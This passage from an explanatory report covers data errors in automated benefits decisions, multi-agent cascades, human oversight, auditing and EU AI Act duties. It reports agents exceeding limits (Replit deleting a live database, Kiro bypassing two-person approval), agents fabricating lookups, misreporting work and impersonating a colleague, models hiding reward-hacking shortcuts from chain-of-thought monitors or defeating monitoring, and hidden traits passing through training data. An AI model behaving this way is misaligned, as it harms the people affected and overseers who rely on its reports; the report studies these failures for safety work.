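For example, a value that scores 1.5 on physics, 7 on agreement and 4.2 on the model audit gives 0.5, 2 and 1.2, so S is 2. Any value with S above 1 counts as suspect. S uses the largest result because each test misses some errors, and an average would let two tests that missed an error hide the result of the one that detected it.

The method was tested on artificial data with errors deliberately introduced into 15% of the records. The layers together flagged 81% of the errors, and 85% of the flagged records were wrong. Reviewing the most suspicious 10% of records would find 64% of the errors, and reviewing the top 15% would find 83%, compared with 10% and 15% for random review. In a database of 10,000 records with 1,500 errors, a reviewer who checked the top 1,000 would find about 960 errors instead of 150, assuming the reviewer recognised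 each one.

These percentages depend on the artificial data, as Manoj and colleagues acknowledge, and will differ for other databases. Precision also fell when errors were rarer. When 5% of the records were wrong, only 55% of the flagged records were real errors. The hardest errors to detect were plausible ones, such as a correct measurement attached to a similar material, and the layers caught 55% of them.

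The results from the real database were less reassuring. An automatic gate with only some of these checks stopped 402 of 816 extracted values. Manoj and colleagues compared 112 accepted values from three papers with a reference compiled by hand and found that 30 were defective. Further checks that did not use the reference, mainly wider symmetry rules, caught 21 of the 30. The three papers were a harder test than most because they were dense and one was a scan. Still, nine errors remained even though the laws of physics rule out many wrong values in this field, which they cannot do for data such as a baker's wage.

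A flagged value can have one of five outcomes. Staff accept it if they can explain the flag, perhaps by an unusual temperature during measurement. They repair it if they can verify the correction, but also keep the original. This is worthwhile because 8% of the automatic repairs to apparent decimal-point errors in the artificial data were wrong. They hold a value that they cannot settle, and reject one that is physically impossible. If a model has to use the value before anyone can review it, they give it less weight in training. A value with a suspicion score of 2 gets a quarter of the normal weight.

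Down-weighting suspect values worked almost as well as removing them. A model trained on all the uncorrected data had an average error of 0.175, compared with 0.136 after removal, 0.140 after down-weighting and 0.132 when the data had no errors. Down-weighting is also safer when some strange values are real. But it suits only training data, where each record is one among thousands. An agency that has some doubts about a claimant's tax record cannot withhold a quarter of her payment to reflect them, so it has to resolve the doubts or delay the decision.

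In the same artificial data, 89% of the 20 largest values were errors, because the biggest mistakes produced the most extreme numbers. A fraud model that sends the highest-scoring cases to officials may similarly select for bad data, so that those officials see a higher share of faulty records than the database as a whole contains.

### When a failed test should stop a decision

A busy person can carry on despite a warning, as commanders reportedly did in the Minab case when their systems marked target records as out of date. A stop keeps the pipeline from acting on a value until someone confirms or replaces it. Stopping is better if the decision depends on that value, a mistake would be hard to undo, and the check is right often enough to justify the delay.

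An age limit on employment records would meet these conditions at the invented agency. Of its 1,500 flags based on old records, 800 were wrong, so a stop would prevent a mistake more than half the time. A drift alarm, however, should usually go to the data team first, unless the fault is unmistakable, such as a transfer in which half the wages are missing. Suspending all decisions for each of ten false alarms a day would do more harm than most of the faults the alarm is meant to catch.

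The agency also has to decide what happens during the stop. For someone who already receives a benefit, it can keep paying while staff check the record. For a new claimant, holding the decision means no money arrives, which may hurt the household as much as a wrong refusal. A provisional payment would avoid this, but the agency might have to reclaim some of it. Stopping retraining also has a downside. Shankar and colleagues warn that false alarms can leave a company running an old model that no longer fits current data.

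Someone must be able to lift a stop, or staff will find ways around it. The agency should name that person and require a short note describing the new evidence. "Phoned the bakery, still employed" is a good reason to proceed. "Flag looks right" is not, because it only repeats what the system already reported.

### What belongs on the reviewer's screen

Some doubtful records will still reach a reviewer. The official who opened the bakery worker's file saw a wage but not where it came from. A better screen would have included the following details.

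| Detail | What the official might see | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Tax office, from the bakery's payroll report | Identifies who can correct the record |
| Date last confirmed | 11 weeks ago (copied last night) | Separates an old fact from a recent copy |
| Imputed values, which the pipeline filled in | Rent: no housing record found, £0 entered | Stops a missing value from passing as a real zero |
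| Conflicting records | Claim: no wages. Tax record: £1,600 a month | Presents a disagreement that someone has to resolve |
| Route to independent evidence | The bakery's phone number and a way to request a final payslip | Lets the official find out which record is right |

If nobody recorded when a value was last confirmed, the screen should show that the date is unknown, because a blank space is easy to overlook. It should also show when several records share an origin. Manoj and colleagues recommend storing the number of independent sources behind each value and counting a figure that ten papers copied from one another as one source. Matching wage figures from government databases that all rely on the tax office should also count as one source.

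The pipeline has to preserve these details from the start, because it can't show the reviewer anything an earlier step discarded. In the crystal database, at least 39% of the accepted records matched another record in material, source and every recorded condition, but had a different value. Both values may have been correct measurements under different conditions, but the database no longer contained the detail that would have explained the difference.

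Showing reviewers more information does not necessarily improve their decisions. For example, explanations of a biased model's predictions did not restore the accuracy of the clinicians who saw them. Confidence scores have had mixed results. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), participants predicted strangers' income levels with help from a model. When they could see how confident the model was in each prediction, they relied on it more when its confidence was high, as designers hope, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The paper suggests that improvement may also depend on whether people know something that the model does not.

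If that is right, a confidence score would have done little to help the bakery worker. The score would have been high, because the tax record plainly contradicted her claim. Showing the official the record's date and source is more promising, since these details give the official a reason to doubt the data behind the score. Manoj and colleagues say that a reviewer who has the page, table cell and original wording can check a value in seconds, but they did not time reviewers with and without those details.

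Checking a wage takes longer than looking up a table cell because it depends on someone answering the phone. An official who learns that a record is 11 weeks old, but has only six minutes for the file and no way to reach the bakery, will probably confirm the flag anyway.

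## Agent chains and training runs, where AI systems produce the data

An official with six minutes per file may not have time to contact the bakery, but an agent could email it. Organisations increasingly give agents work like this, and one agent's notes often become another agent's input data. If a note is wrong, the official may receive a false statement that looks like independent evidence.

### How an agent's mistake becomes a verified fact

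Suppose the benefits agency uses three agents. One contacts employers, one assesses claims and one writes a summary for the official. The first agent emails the bakery to ask whether the woman still works there. An automatic reply thanks it for its message "about a member of our staff" and promises an answer within two working days.

| Step | What happens | What the next step receives |
|---|---|---|
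| Contact | The agent takes the automatic reply for an answer | "Bakery replied: claimant is a member of staff" |
| Storage | The system saves the note but not the email | The same note, with no source attached |
| Assessment | The second agent finds that the note agrees with the tax record | "Two sources show current employment" |
| Summary | The third agent shortens the assessment | "Employment verified with employer" |
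| Decision | The official reads the summary and confirms the flag | An instruction to stop the payments |

Only the first agent made a clear mistake. The others handled what they received reasonably enough, but the wording became more certain at each step while the evidence stayed the same. Two days later, the bakery replied that the woman had left. The claim was already closed, so the email went into a log that no agent reads.

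The official would have been better off without the agents, because a file containing only the tax record would at least have shown that nobody had asked the bakery.

### Where errors enter long tasks

Real agent failures often look like this one. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* examines 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that required research. The researchers had Claude read each run from start to finish and find the earliest error that led to the failure. The median error occurred 18% of the way through a run, and the median delay before an error surfaced was 67% of the run's length.

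In 42% of the runs, an agent had adequate information but made a wrong decision. In 26%, it made something up, such as a lookup it had never performed. Another 11% began as the bakery case did, with an agent misreading or ignoring something it had received.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs an agent received the evidence and never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on. One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

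These figures show that many failures were avoidable with information the system already had. They cover only failures, so they don't measure how often agents ignore evidence in general.

In 29 runs, an agent or tool flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agent changed its next action without correcting the false premise behind it, so the same problem came back in another form.

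The researchers also had Claude judge which controls could have reached each error. More than one control could apply to the same run.

| Control | Failed runs within its reach | What it would do in the bakery case |
|---|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the unused evidence | 74% | Compare the note with the bakery's email |
| Task rules fixed at the start | 67% | Define what counts as an employer's confirmation |
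| Checking a belief against the outside world before acting | 43% | Look for a new email before stopping payments |
| A rule for stalled work | 40% | Hold the claim if no real answer arrives |
| Provenance for stored facts | 38% | Reject a note that has no email attached |
| Human review | 33% | Have the official open the email |

Claude judged provenance to be the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other control, and human review in none. It was assessing what might have worked, because nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. No person checked a sample of Claude's annotations either, but earlier human labels give some support for where it placed the errors. In the 88 runs where people had already marked the decisive mistake, Claude's choice was within one step of theirs 59% of the time.

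Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or a rule for when to stop, so a restart would have repeated it.

In 26 of 58 runs in one collection, a content filter stopped the coordinating agent. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labelled the collection blamed a different agent for 21 of those failures. A reviewer who saw only the answer would have had no sign that the work was unfinished.

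### Damaged evidence and inherited mistakes

While the 95 runs show what went wrong after the fact, Rahman (2026) damaged evidence on purpose in *Evidence-State Reliability Under Controlled Degradation*. The study used four versions of 60 cases based on consumer complaints about financial companies: one clean, one compressed so that details disappeared, one with parts missing and one with conflicting information. A language model, GLM-5.2, processed every version in three stages: it made a decision, audited the decision and handled cases that needed escalation.

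The success rate fell at every stage for every kind of damage. But the outputs tended to follow the required format slightly more often than before, so a test that checked only format would have missed the decline and might have shown an improvement. Among correctly formatted outputs, the audit stage always detected the damage, but the escalation stage never recovered from it.

This was one run with one model, and the measure of success relied on the model's own verdict on each case, so some of the decline may reflect the model correctly refusing to endorse poor evidence. Even so, detecting a bad record doesn't restore the missing data. A later agent at the benefits agency might flag the note about the bakery as suspect, but it can't recover an email that the system never saved, so it would have to contact the bakery again.

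*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI agents perform on software projects when they have to build on their own earlier work. It tested 12 models on 98 development tasks from seven open-source projects in two ways. In one, every task began from a correct copy of the code. In the other, the agent continued from whatever code it had produced in earlier tasks.

They scored each task on two measures. Recall is the share of required new tests that the agent made pass. Precision falls when the agent breaks tests that used to pass:

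precision = (tests fixed + 1) ÷ (tests fixed + tests broken + 1)

The score is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, so it is low if either is low. For example, an agent that fixes 15 of 20 required tests and breaks 15 others has a recall of 75%, a precision of 52% and a score of 61%.

Agents scored above 80% when tasks began from correct code. When they continued from their own code, the best score was 38%, and no model fully completed more than 13.4% of the tasks. On one project, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 93% to 21%. Agents kept adding new features at a fairly steady rate but became worse at keeping the old ones working. Deng and colleagues tracked individual broken tests through one model's later tasks and found that inherited failures made up a growing share of the problems.

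The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and newer ones are much more capable, so the percentages do not describe today's best agents. The comparison is more informative than the scores, because the same models did the same tasks and the main difference was the state of the code they started from. This gives the benefits agency a reason to build each new assessment from source records rather than from the summary an agent wrote last time.

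Agents that read more of the code before changing it generally did better, but this is only an association, since a stronger model may both read more and make fewer mistakes. Agents that repeatedly edited the same files without running tests did worst.

### Why a second model may agree with a wrong answer

Adding a second model may not prevent these failures. A judge that read the unused evidence could have caught 74% of them, but a model that reads only the first one's note has nothing to check it against. The second model may also make the same mistakes on its own, because language models learn from similar data by similar methods.

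Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this overlap across more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If two models pick wrong answers at random on a four-option question, they agree only a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar errors. Larger and more accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies. Buying the checker from another company may therefore help less than expected.

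The 60% covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it is not the chance that a second model repeats the first one's mistake. That chance also depends on how often the second model gets the same questions wrong. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model answers 1,000 four-option questions and gets 100 wrong. A second model with the same error rate and independent mistakes would get about 10 of those 100 wrong, and would choose the same wrong answer on about three. If the second model instead gets half of the 100 wrong and chooses the same wrong answer 60% of the time, the two will agree on 30 wrong answers, and a reviewer who checks only disagreements will miss all of them.

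A yes-or-no decision is worse in this respect because it has only one wrong answer. If two models are both wrong about whether the claimant still works at the bakery, they always agree.

AI judges can also overrate models similar to themselves. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after accounting for accuracy. It also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

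A second model is still useful, because it can catch careless mistakes for little money and read far more of a log than a person can. The agency would gain most by giving it different evidence. A checker that reads the bakery's email has a good chance of spotting the error even if it is a copy of the first model, whereas a better model that reads only the summary does not.

### How well people find agents' errors

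People also have trouble with agents' logs. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent's normal display, which showed its plan, actions and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and the person and the agent together got it wrong in 10 of 12 attempts.

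Another participant asked for garlic puffs and fries with a pizza. According to the agent's log, it had added three items to the basket. The participant believed this, although the browser on the screen correctly showed only two. The participant relied on the agent's account of its own action, as the benefits official did.

In the second study, people who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when they saw the process as a flowchart and 65% when they saw a list of requirements and assumptions. The tasks were not evenly balanced between the designs, which may explain some of the gap.

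Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built an interface around the list and linked each item to the relevant part of the log. Participants found errors in 230 seconds on average instead of 271, but their accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%, or two more correct judgements out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, and that the small gain came from accepting more of the right ones.

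Participants' confidence changed more than their accuracy. When they missed an error, they rated their confidence at 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 with the old one. The estimates are rough because there were only 12 participants, but an organisation that asks reviewers whether a new interface helps could easily get the wrong answer. A green tick beside a requirement came from the agent's own reasoning, so the tick was wrong whenever the agent incorrectly classed the requirement as met.

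### Approving every step or guarding the irreversible ones

Errors tend to enter early, which is a reason to have the official approve every step, but doing so leaves little time for each approval. Suppose the benefits agents take 40 steps per claim and the official still has six minutes. The official then has nine seconds per step, compared with the full six minutes if only the instruction to stop payments needs approval.

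Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, review earlier research on "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. They argue that an approver has to keep track of the agent's goal, plan, current state and earlier actions, and that current interfaces help little with this. Approving the plan in advance is quicker, but experienced programmers tend to assume that the agent will follow its plan.

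Fewer approvals also carry risks. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, studied 695 reported incidents and found 12 kinds of failure in the interaction between people and agents. All 12 occurred whether people took part in each contribution or the agent worked largely alone. When agents worked more independently, the incidents included harm to people who had never used the agent and actions that nobody could undo. Incident databases leave out uneventful use, so they cannot show which arrangement fails more often.

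Two of the incidents show that a checkpoint needs technical enforcement. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a business's live database during a freeze on changes. In the same year Amazon's Kiro agent inherited an engineer's access rights, got past a rule that two people must approve changes, and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. In both cases people had set a limit, but the agent was still technically able to exceed it. An agency that wants an official to approve any stop to payments should therefore withhold the agent's access to the payment system until the official has approved it.

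A checkpoint before irreversible actions will also miss harm that builds up gradually. Every edit in the software experiments was reversible, and the projects still deteriorated. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner for a file location. The agent renamed its account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A time limit would have ended that run with less effort than having a person approve each turn.

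For most long tasks, it is probably better for a person to approve the few actions that are hard to undo and for automatic rules to cover the steps in between. The rules can require a source for every stored fact and stop work that makes no progress. The approver also has to see the original evidence, because an official who saw only "Employment verified with employer" would not have helped the bakery worker. Approving each step still suits short or unfamiliar tasks, where a person can follow what the agent is doing.

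These rules are easier to impose when one organisation runs all the agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* points out that an organisation loses some control when its agents deal with other organisations' agents. If the tax office had its own agent, the benefits agency could reject an answer that lacked a source, but it could not correct the tax office's stored notes.

Careless approvals can also have longer-lasting effects, because developers train many models on human feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this training may reinforce whatever tired overseers let through.

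### When training changes what overseers read

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. Developers check this text, called the chain of thought, for signs of misbehaviour that the final answer does not reveal. The text is useful evidence only if it reflects what the model is doing, and a fault in training can weaken that connection.

Reinforcement learning, a common training method, adjusts a model to earn a higher reward. Developers may penalize shortcuts, such as making a test pass without solving the underlying problem. Penalizing the shortcut itself encourages the model to do the work properly, but if the penalty applies to the model's written reasoning, the model can avoid it by not mentioning the shortcut.

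Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, while the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

A monitor that counted only openly discussed shortcuts would have reported a large improvement. Suppose the second pair of figures are shares of all the shortcuts the model took, and that it did the same number of tasks before and after the fault. For every 100 shortcuts it took before, it would have discussed about 89 and left 11 unmentioned. Afterwards it would have discussed about 35 and left 20 unmentioned. The monitor would have shown a 61% drop, while the total fell by 46% and the number of unmentioned shortcuts nearly doubled. If the figures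 are instead shares of all tasks, unmentioned shortcuts more than tripled.

This fault is especially awkward for oversight because the misplaced penalty changed the evidence about the model's behaviour in general, whereas an out-of-date tax record misleads the reviewer about only one person. Reading the same reasoning more closely would not have helped much, because it no longer mentioned the shortcuts. The developer had to compare what the model wrote with what it did.

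Anthropic has disclosed similar accidents. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, lists several. While Anthropic was training Claude Mythos, a technical error exposed about 8% of the chains of thought (CoT) to the reward function, the part of the training system that scores the model. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed a much smaller number in Opus 4.6, and Redwood Research argues that Anthropic should have changed its process after finding that one.

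Exposure does not necessarily cause damage, because a reward function that receives the model's reasoning may barely respond to it. The 8% figure does not measure how much the model's writing changed. The Google case is stronger evidence of harm because it includes a change in behaviour. Still, the repeated errors at Anthropic suggest that this type of fault is easy to introduce and hard to notice. An automatic test that blocks any reward input containing the model's reasoning would be a simple safeguard, similar to a check for weekly pay entered in a monthly column.

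*CoT Monitoring*, an earlier OpenAI paper, reports that a small amount of deliberate training pressure on the reasoning produced more capable and better-behaved agents, which makes such training tempting. With too much pressure, the agents hid their intentions and continued to cheat at a significant rate. Because this is difficult to detect, the paper suggests that developers may have to give up some of the benefit and avoid strong pressure on the reasoning.

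The effect also depends on the kind of reward. *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought* distinguishes rewards that conflict with clear reasoning from those that support it or don't affect it. In one experiment, a model had to track coin flips under a penalty for long answers, and it began to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty. Nobody was trying to hide anything, so developers also need to watch for rewards that have no obvious connection with oversight.

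In its safety report for Gemini 4 Argon, Google says it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. The blogger thezvi, who quotes the report in *Gemini 4 Argon*, thinks practices like these have not noticeably weakened monitoring so far, but that monitoring is becoming harder for other reasons. Argon's reasoning is readable by default, but the model can often defeat monitoring when it has a motive to, though it then performs somewhat worse on hard tasks.

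A benefits agency that buys a model cannot tell from a claimant's file whether an accident like this happened during training. Its officials should therefore treat the model's written reasoning as a guide to what to check, and read the bakery's email before believing the model's explanation of it.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Faults in model-generated training data can be even harder to see. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a language model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. They discarded any output that was not a plain list of numbers, then trained a copy of the original model on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards, although the data never mentioned an animal.

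A second experiment used a model that had developed harmful behaviour from training on insecure computer code. The researchers filtered its number lists more strictly and removed numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A model trained on those lists still gave harmful answers to about 10% of a set of ordinary questions, compared with less than 1% for the control models.

Practitioners told Kapania and colleagues that they often scrolled through synthetic examples. Someone who inspected this data that way would have found nothing wrong with it. Cloud and colleagues also had language models look for the hidden trait, but the models could not reliably detect it either.

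The effect appeared when the two models had the same or a closely related starting point, but generally not when they came from different families. To explain this, Cloud and colleagues show mathematically that if two models start with the same parameters, a small training step on the first model's outputs cannot move the second model away from the first, and usually moves it closer, whatever the outputs are about.

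Later tests suggest the transfer is also fragile. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a few places in the data where models with different traits would have produced different text. Leaving those places out of training mostly removed the effect, and rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

The experiments used deliberately altered models and a lot of data from a single source, so they don't show how often this happens in practice. The closest everyday case is a developer who uses one version of a model to generate training data for the next. That developer needs a record of which model produced each dataset and how that model was trained, and must test the new model's behaviour as well as inspect the data.

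Using a model from a different family to generate the data would reduce this risk, but ordinary labelling mistakes would still pass from one model to the next.

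## Testing the review and repairing a cascade

A developer who suspects that a fault has passed into a new model can test the model on questions with known answers. The benefits agency can test its officials in a similar way, and it needs to because its ordinary records don't show how many wrong flags they miss.

### Why the override rate misleads

The agency already has the override rate, but that rate doesn't measure how well officials distinguish wrong flags from correct ones. In the 100,000-claim example, officials override 766 of 5,000 flags, or 15%. If tired officials rejected the same number at random, the override rate would be identical, but they would correct only about 273 of the 1,780 wrong flags and would let through about 493 cases of real misreporting.

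The override rate also depends on the model. If a better model made half as many visible errors, equally skilled officials would override 423 of 4,510 flags, or 9%. A manager who saw the rate fall from 15% to 9% might conclude that the officials had begun to rubber-stamp flags, even though they were working as carefully as before.

*Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how research on airport security avoids this confusion by separating four outcomes. In the benefits agency, an official can reject a wrong flag, confirm a wrong flag, reject a correct flag or confirm a correct flag. An override count combines the rejected wrong flags with the rejected correct ones. The agency therefore needs both the catch rate, which is the share of wrong flags that officials reject, and the share of correct flags they reject. The catch rate alone is not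 enough because an official who rejected every flag would have a perfect one.

### Projected threats at airports

Airports have long tested their baggage screeners during ordinary work. Real bombs and guns almost never appear in hand luggage, and people tend to miss things that seldom appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag contains a threat and then gets feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who catch less than a minimum share of the projected threats to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

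Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) examined whether the test images look real in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* They took 600 projected images from a European airport with an average hit rate of 88% and had 51 of its screeners rate them. About 34% of the images looked unrealistic. In some, the software had placed the threat badly, for example so that it seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. In others, the threat was somewhere no attacker would put it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of the threats projected onto loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those projected into bags.

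Unrealistic images are probably easier to spot, so the 88% likely overstates how well screeners detect real threats. If they caught every unrealistic image, they caught about 82% of the realistic ones, since 0.34 × 100% + 0.66 × 82% ≈ 88%.

The evidence that projected threats improve detection is weaker than their wide use suggests. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect detection to improve because threats appear more often and feedback motivates people. But they did not compare screeners with and without projected threats, and the studies they cite on feedback and mental performance were about sleep-deprived people and reaction times. Hit rates on projected threats do seem useful for comparing screeners, because screeners with higher rates also do better in a certification test.

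### Seeding the benefits review

A seeded error is a known error that an organisation places among real cases to measure whether the review finds it. Suppose the agency adds 100 invented claims with wrong flags to the officials' normal work, and they catch 70. The estimated catch rate is 70%, with a 95% margin of

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.09

or about nine percentage points either way. Halving the margin would take 400 seeds. If ten officials shared the 100 seeds equally, the margin for each person would be about 28 points, which is far too wide for judging individuals.

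If all 100 seeds are errors visible in the file, the test gives no information about out-of-date records, of which the same officials may catch only 10%. The agency needs a separate set of seeds for them. It can then weight the two results by each fault's share of the real wrong flags:

0.55 × 70% + 0.45 × 10% = 43%

A fair seed for an out-of-date record has to look like the bakery worker's file, with the contradicting evidence outside the file. For example, officials who call the employer's number could reach a member of the test team, who confirms that the claimant has left the job. The seed then tests whether officials look for evidence when nothing in the file prompts them to. Seeds should also vary in how obvious they are, because the experts who scored teaching videos missed small errors more often than large ones.

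The agency should tell officials that it uses seeds, but not which cases are seeds. It also has to remove the seeds before they reach the payment system, the monthly statistics or the next model's training data. Otherwise the test would add false labels of its own.

### Second opinions, source audits and appeals

In a blind second review, another official decides the same case without seeing the first decision. Disagreements can reveal carelessness or unclear rules. The second review also gives an estimate of the catch rate, calculated as the share of the errors found by the second official that the first also found. If the second official is as good as the first and reviews all 5,000 flags, each finds 766 errors, 488 of which both find, so the estimate is 64%. This is too high because both officials miss most of the out-of-date records, and the calculation leaves out errors that neither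 finds.

A source audit takes a random sample of the flags that officials confirmed and checks the records with the employers. In the example, officials confirm 4,234 flags, of which 1,014 are wrong. An audit of 100 would take about 17 hours and find about 24 errors, give or take eight. The auditor would then estimate between 660 and 1,370 wrong decisions across all the confirmed flags. Officials corrected another 766 errors, so their catch rate would be between 36% and 54%. The auditor would also learn that about 17 of the 24 errors came from out-of-date records.

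This calculation assumes that every override was right, so the agency should audit some rejected flags too. It should also check some claims that the model never flagged, because no official has looked at them.

Appeals are the easiest to count but give the worst estimate of the errors that remain after review. If one in ten of the people affected by the 1,014 wrong decisions appealed and won, the agency would see 101 reversals. If it assumed these were all its remaining errors, it would calculate a catch rate of 88%.

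| Test of the same review | Estimated catch rate | Why it differs from the true 43% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 seeds, all visible in the file | 70% | No out-of-date records among the seeds |
| Blind second review of the same files | 64% | Both officials miss most record errors |
| Source audit of 100 confirmed flags | 36% to 54% | Chance differences in a small sample |
| Successful appeals | 88% | Most people do not appeal |

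If the agency can run only one test, it should audit confirmed cases against the source. Seeded faults are better for tracking changes from month to month or testing a new screen, because the agency knows the right answer at once. But it can only seed faults it has already thought of, and an audit may find others.

### Stopping, tracing and reopening decisions

Suppose the agency handles 100,000 claims a month and an audit exposes the out-of-date records after four months. By then the model has produced 20,000 flags, and 2,880 people have wrongly lost payments because of old records. Repairing the data supply would protect future claimants but would not help these people.

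The agency should first stop the decisions that depend on the suspect data. It can hold flags that rely on unconfirmed employment records and continue with the rest. Engineers should save a copy of the data, model and settings before anyone repairs the pipeline, because a repair can destroy the evidence of what went wrong.

Engineers then have to find out when the fault began, which may be long before anyone noticed it. If the agency keeps daily copies of its data, they can check the middle day of the period in which the fault could have begun, then the middle of whichever half contains the start, and so on. Seven checks are enough for 120 days. This works well for a sudden fault such as a broken join. A backlog that grew slowly has no clear first day, so the agency should pick a date early enough to include the doubtful cases.

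Next, staff trace every decision that used the faulty data. For this they need what Darapaneni and colleagues call "decision–action lineage", an auditable chain from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. Where agents do the work, the chain includes each handoff between them.

With such a record, the agency can search for flags based on employment records that nobody had recently confirmed. Staff then need to reopen only 6,000 of the 20,000 flags, which takes 1,000 hours instead of about 3,300 at ten minutes each. If the tax office's transfer had dropped the date of last confirmation, staff could not run this search and would have to reopen all 20,000. A random check of the other 14,000 flags would show whether the search had missed any affected cases.

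For each reopened case, staff should get new evidence from the employer or the claimant. A different official should then decide without seeing the earlier outcome. If staff recognise 90% of the errors, they will restore payments to about 2,590 people and miss about 290. At least half of the people who lost payments after a flag based on an old record lost them wrongly, which is a good reason to pay all of them provisionally until the checks are complete.

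The agency should do all of this without waiting for claimants to ask. It should write to them, identify the wrong record, state what it owes and explain how to claim for further losses, such as late fees on rent. It should contact them in more than one way, because many people in Michigan never saw the questionnaires in their online accounts. It also needs to warn any organisation that used the flag, such as the housing department that found it in a shared database.

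Corrections have to start with the tax office, because if the agency corrects only its own copy, the next nightly transfer will overwrite the correction. Staff can then correct the other copies, any notes that agents have stored, and the labels. In four months, officials' decisions created 4,056 false cases of misreported income. Reopening the old-record flags would remove most of the 2,880 that came from out-of-date records, but it is not designed to find the 1,176 that came from visible errors. If a model has already learned from the false labels, the agency has to retrain it and test the final decisions again.

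### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act covers parts of this work, but most of the relevant duties do not apply yet. The Act calls the organisation that develops a system the provider and the organisation that uses it the deployer. It classes as high-risk the systems that public authorities use to grant, reduce or withdraw essential benefits. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main duties for these and the other uses in the Act's Annex III to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates are fixed regardless of when technical standards are ready, so companies should not count on another extension.

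The Act will cover systems already in use on those dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that doesn't significantly change its model's design could therefore go more than three and a half years from now without having to meet these duties.

*Article 10 Data and data governance*, reproduced on the website RGPD, contains the rules on training data. The European Commission publishes the other main provisions online: *Article 14* on human oversight, *Article 26* on deployers, and *Article 73* on serious incidents.

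| Duty | Who has it | What the Act requires | What it leaves open in the bakery case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | Provider | Suitable management of training, validation and test data, including its origin | The claimant's live record |
| Human oversight | Provider and deployer | A system that people can understand, override and stop; overseers with competence, training, authority and support | Independent evidence |
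| Input data | Deployer, as far as it controls the data | Data that is relevant and sufficiently representative | Whether one person's record is current |
| Logs | Deployer, as far as it controls them | Keeping them for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise | Faults that began earlier |
| Serious incidents | Provider, with notice from the deployer | A report within 15 days, or sooner for the gravest cases, then an investigation and corrective action | Reopening past decisions |

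The oversight rules mostly concern how people handle the system's output, so an agency could follow all of them and still not give its official the bakery's letter. For remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd, Article 14 requires at least two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. National or EU law can waive this for police and border authorities. Two people may well notice when an algorithm confuses two faces. But if the stored photograph has the wrong name attached, both can match the faces correctly and still identify the wrong person.

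The input-data duty comes closest to addressing the bakery worker's problem. However, her tax record was relevant to her claim, and the tax data as a whole could represent claimants well even though her entry was wrong. The agency could also argue that the tax office controls the data.

Six months of logs would cover the four-month fault, but not cascades that take two or three years to surface. An agency that deletes its logs as soon as the Act allows may be unable to trace the earliest decisions.

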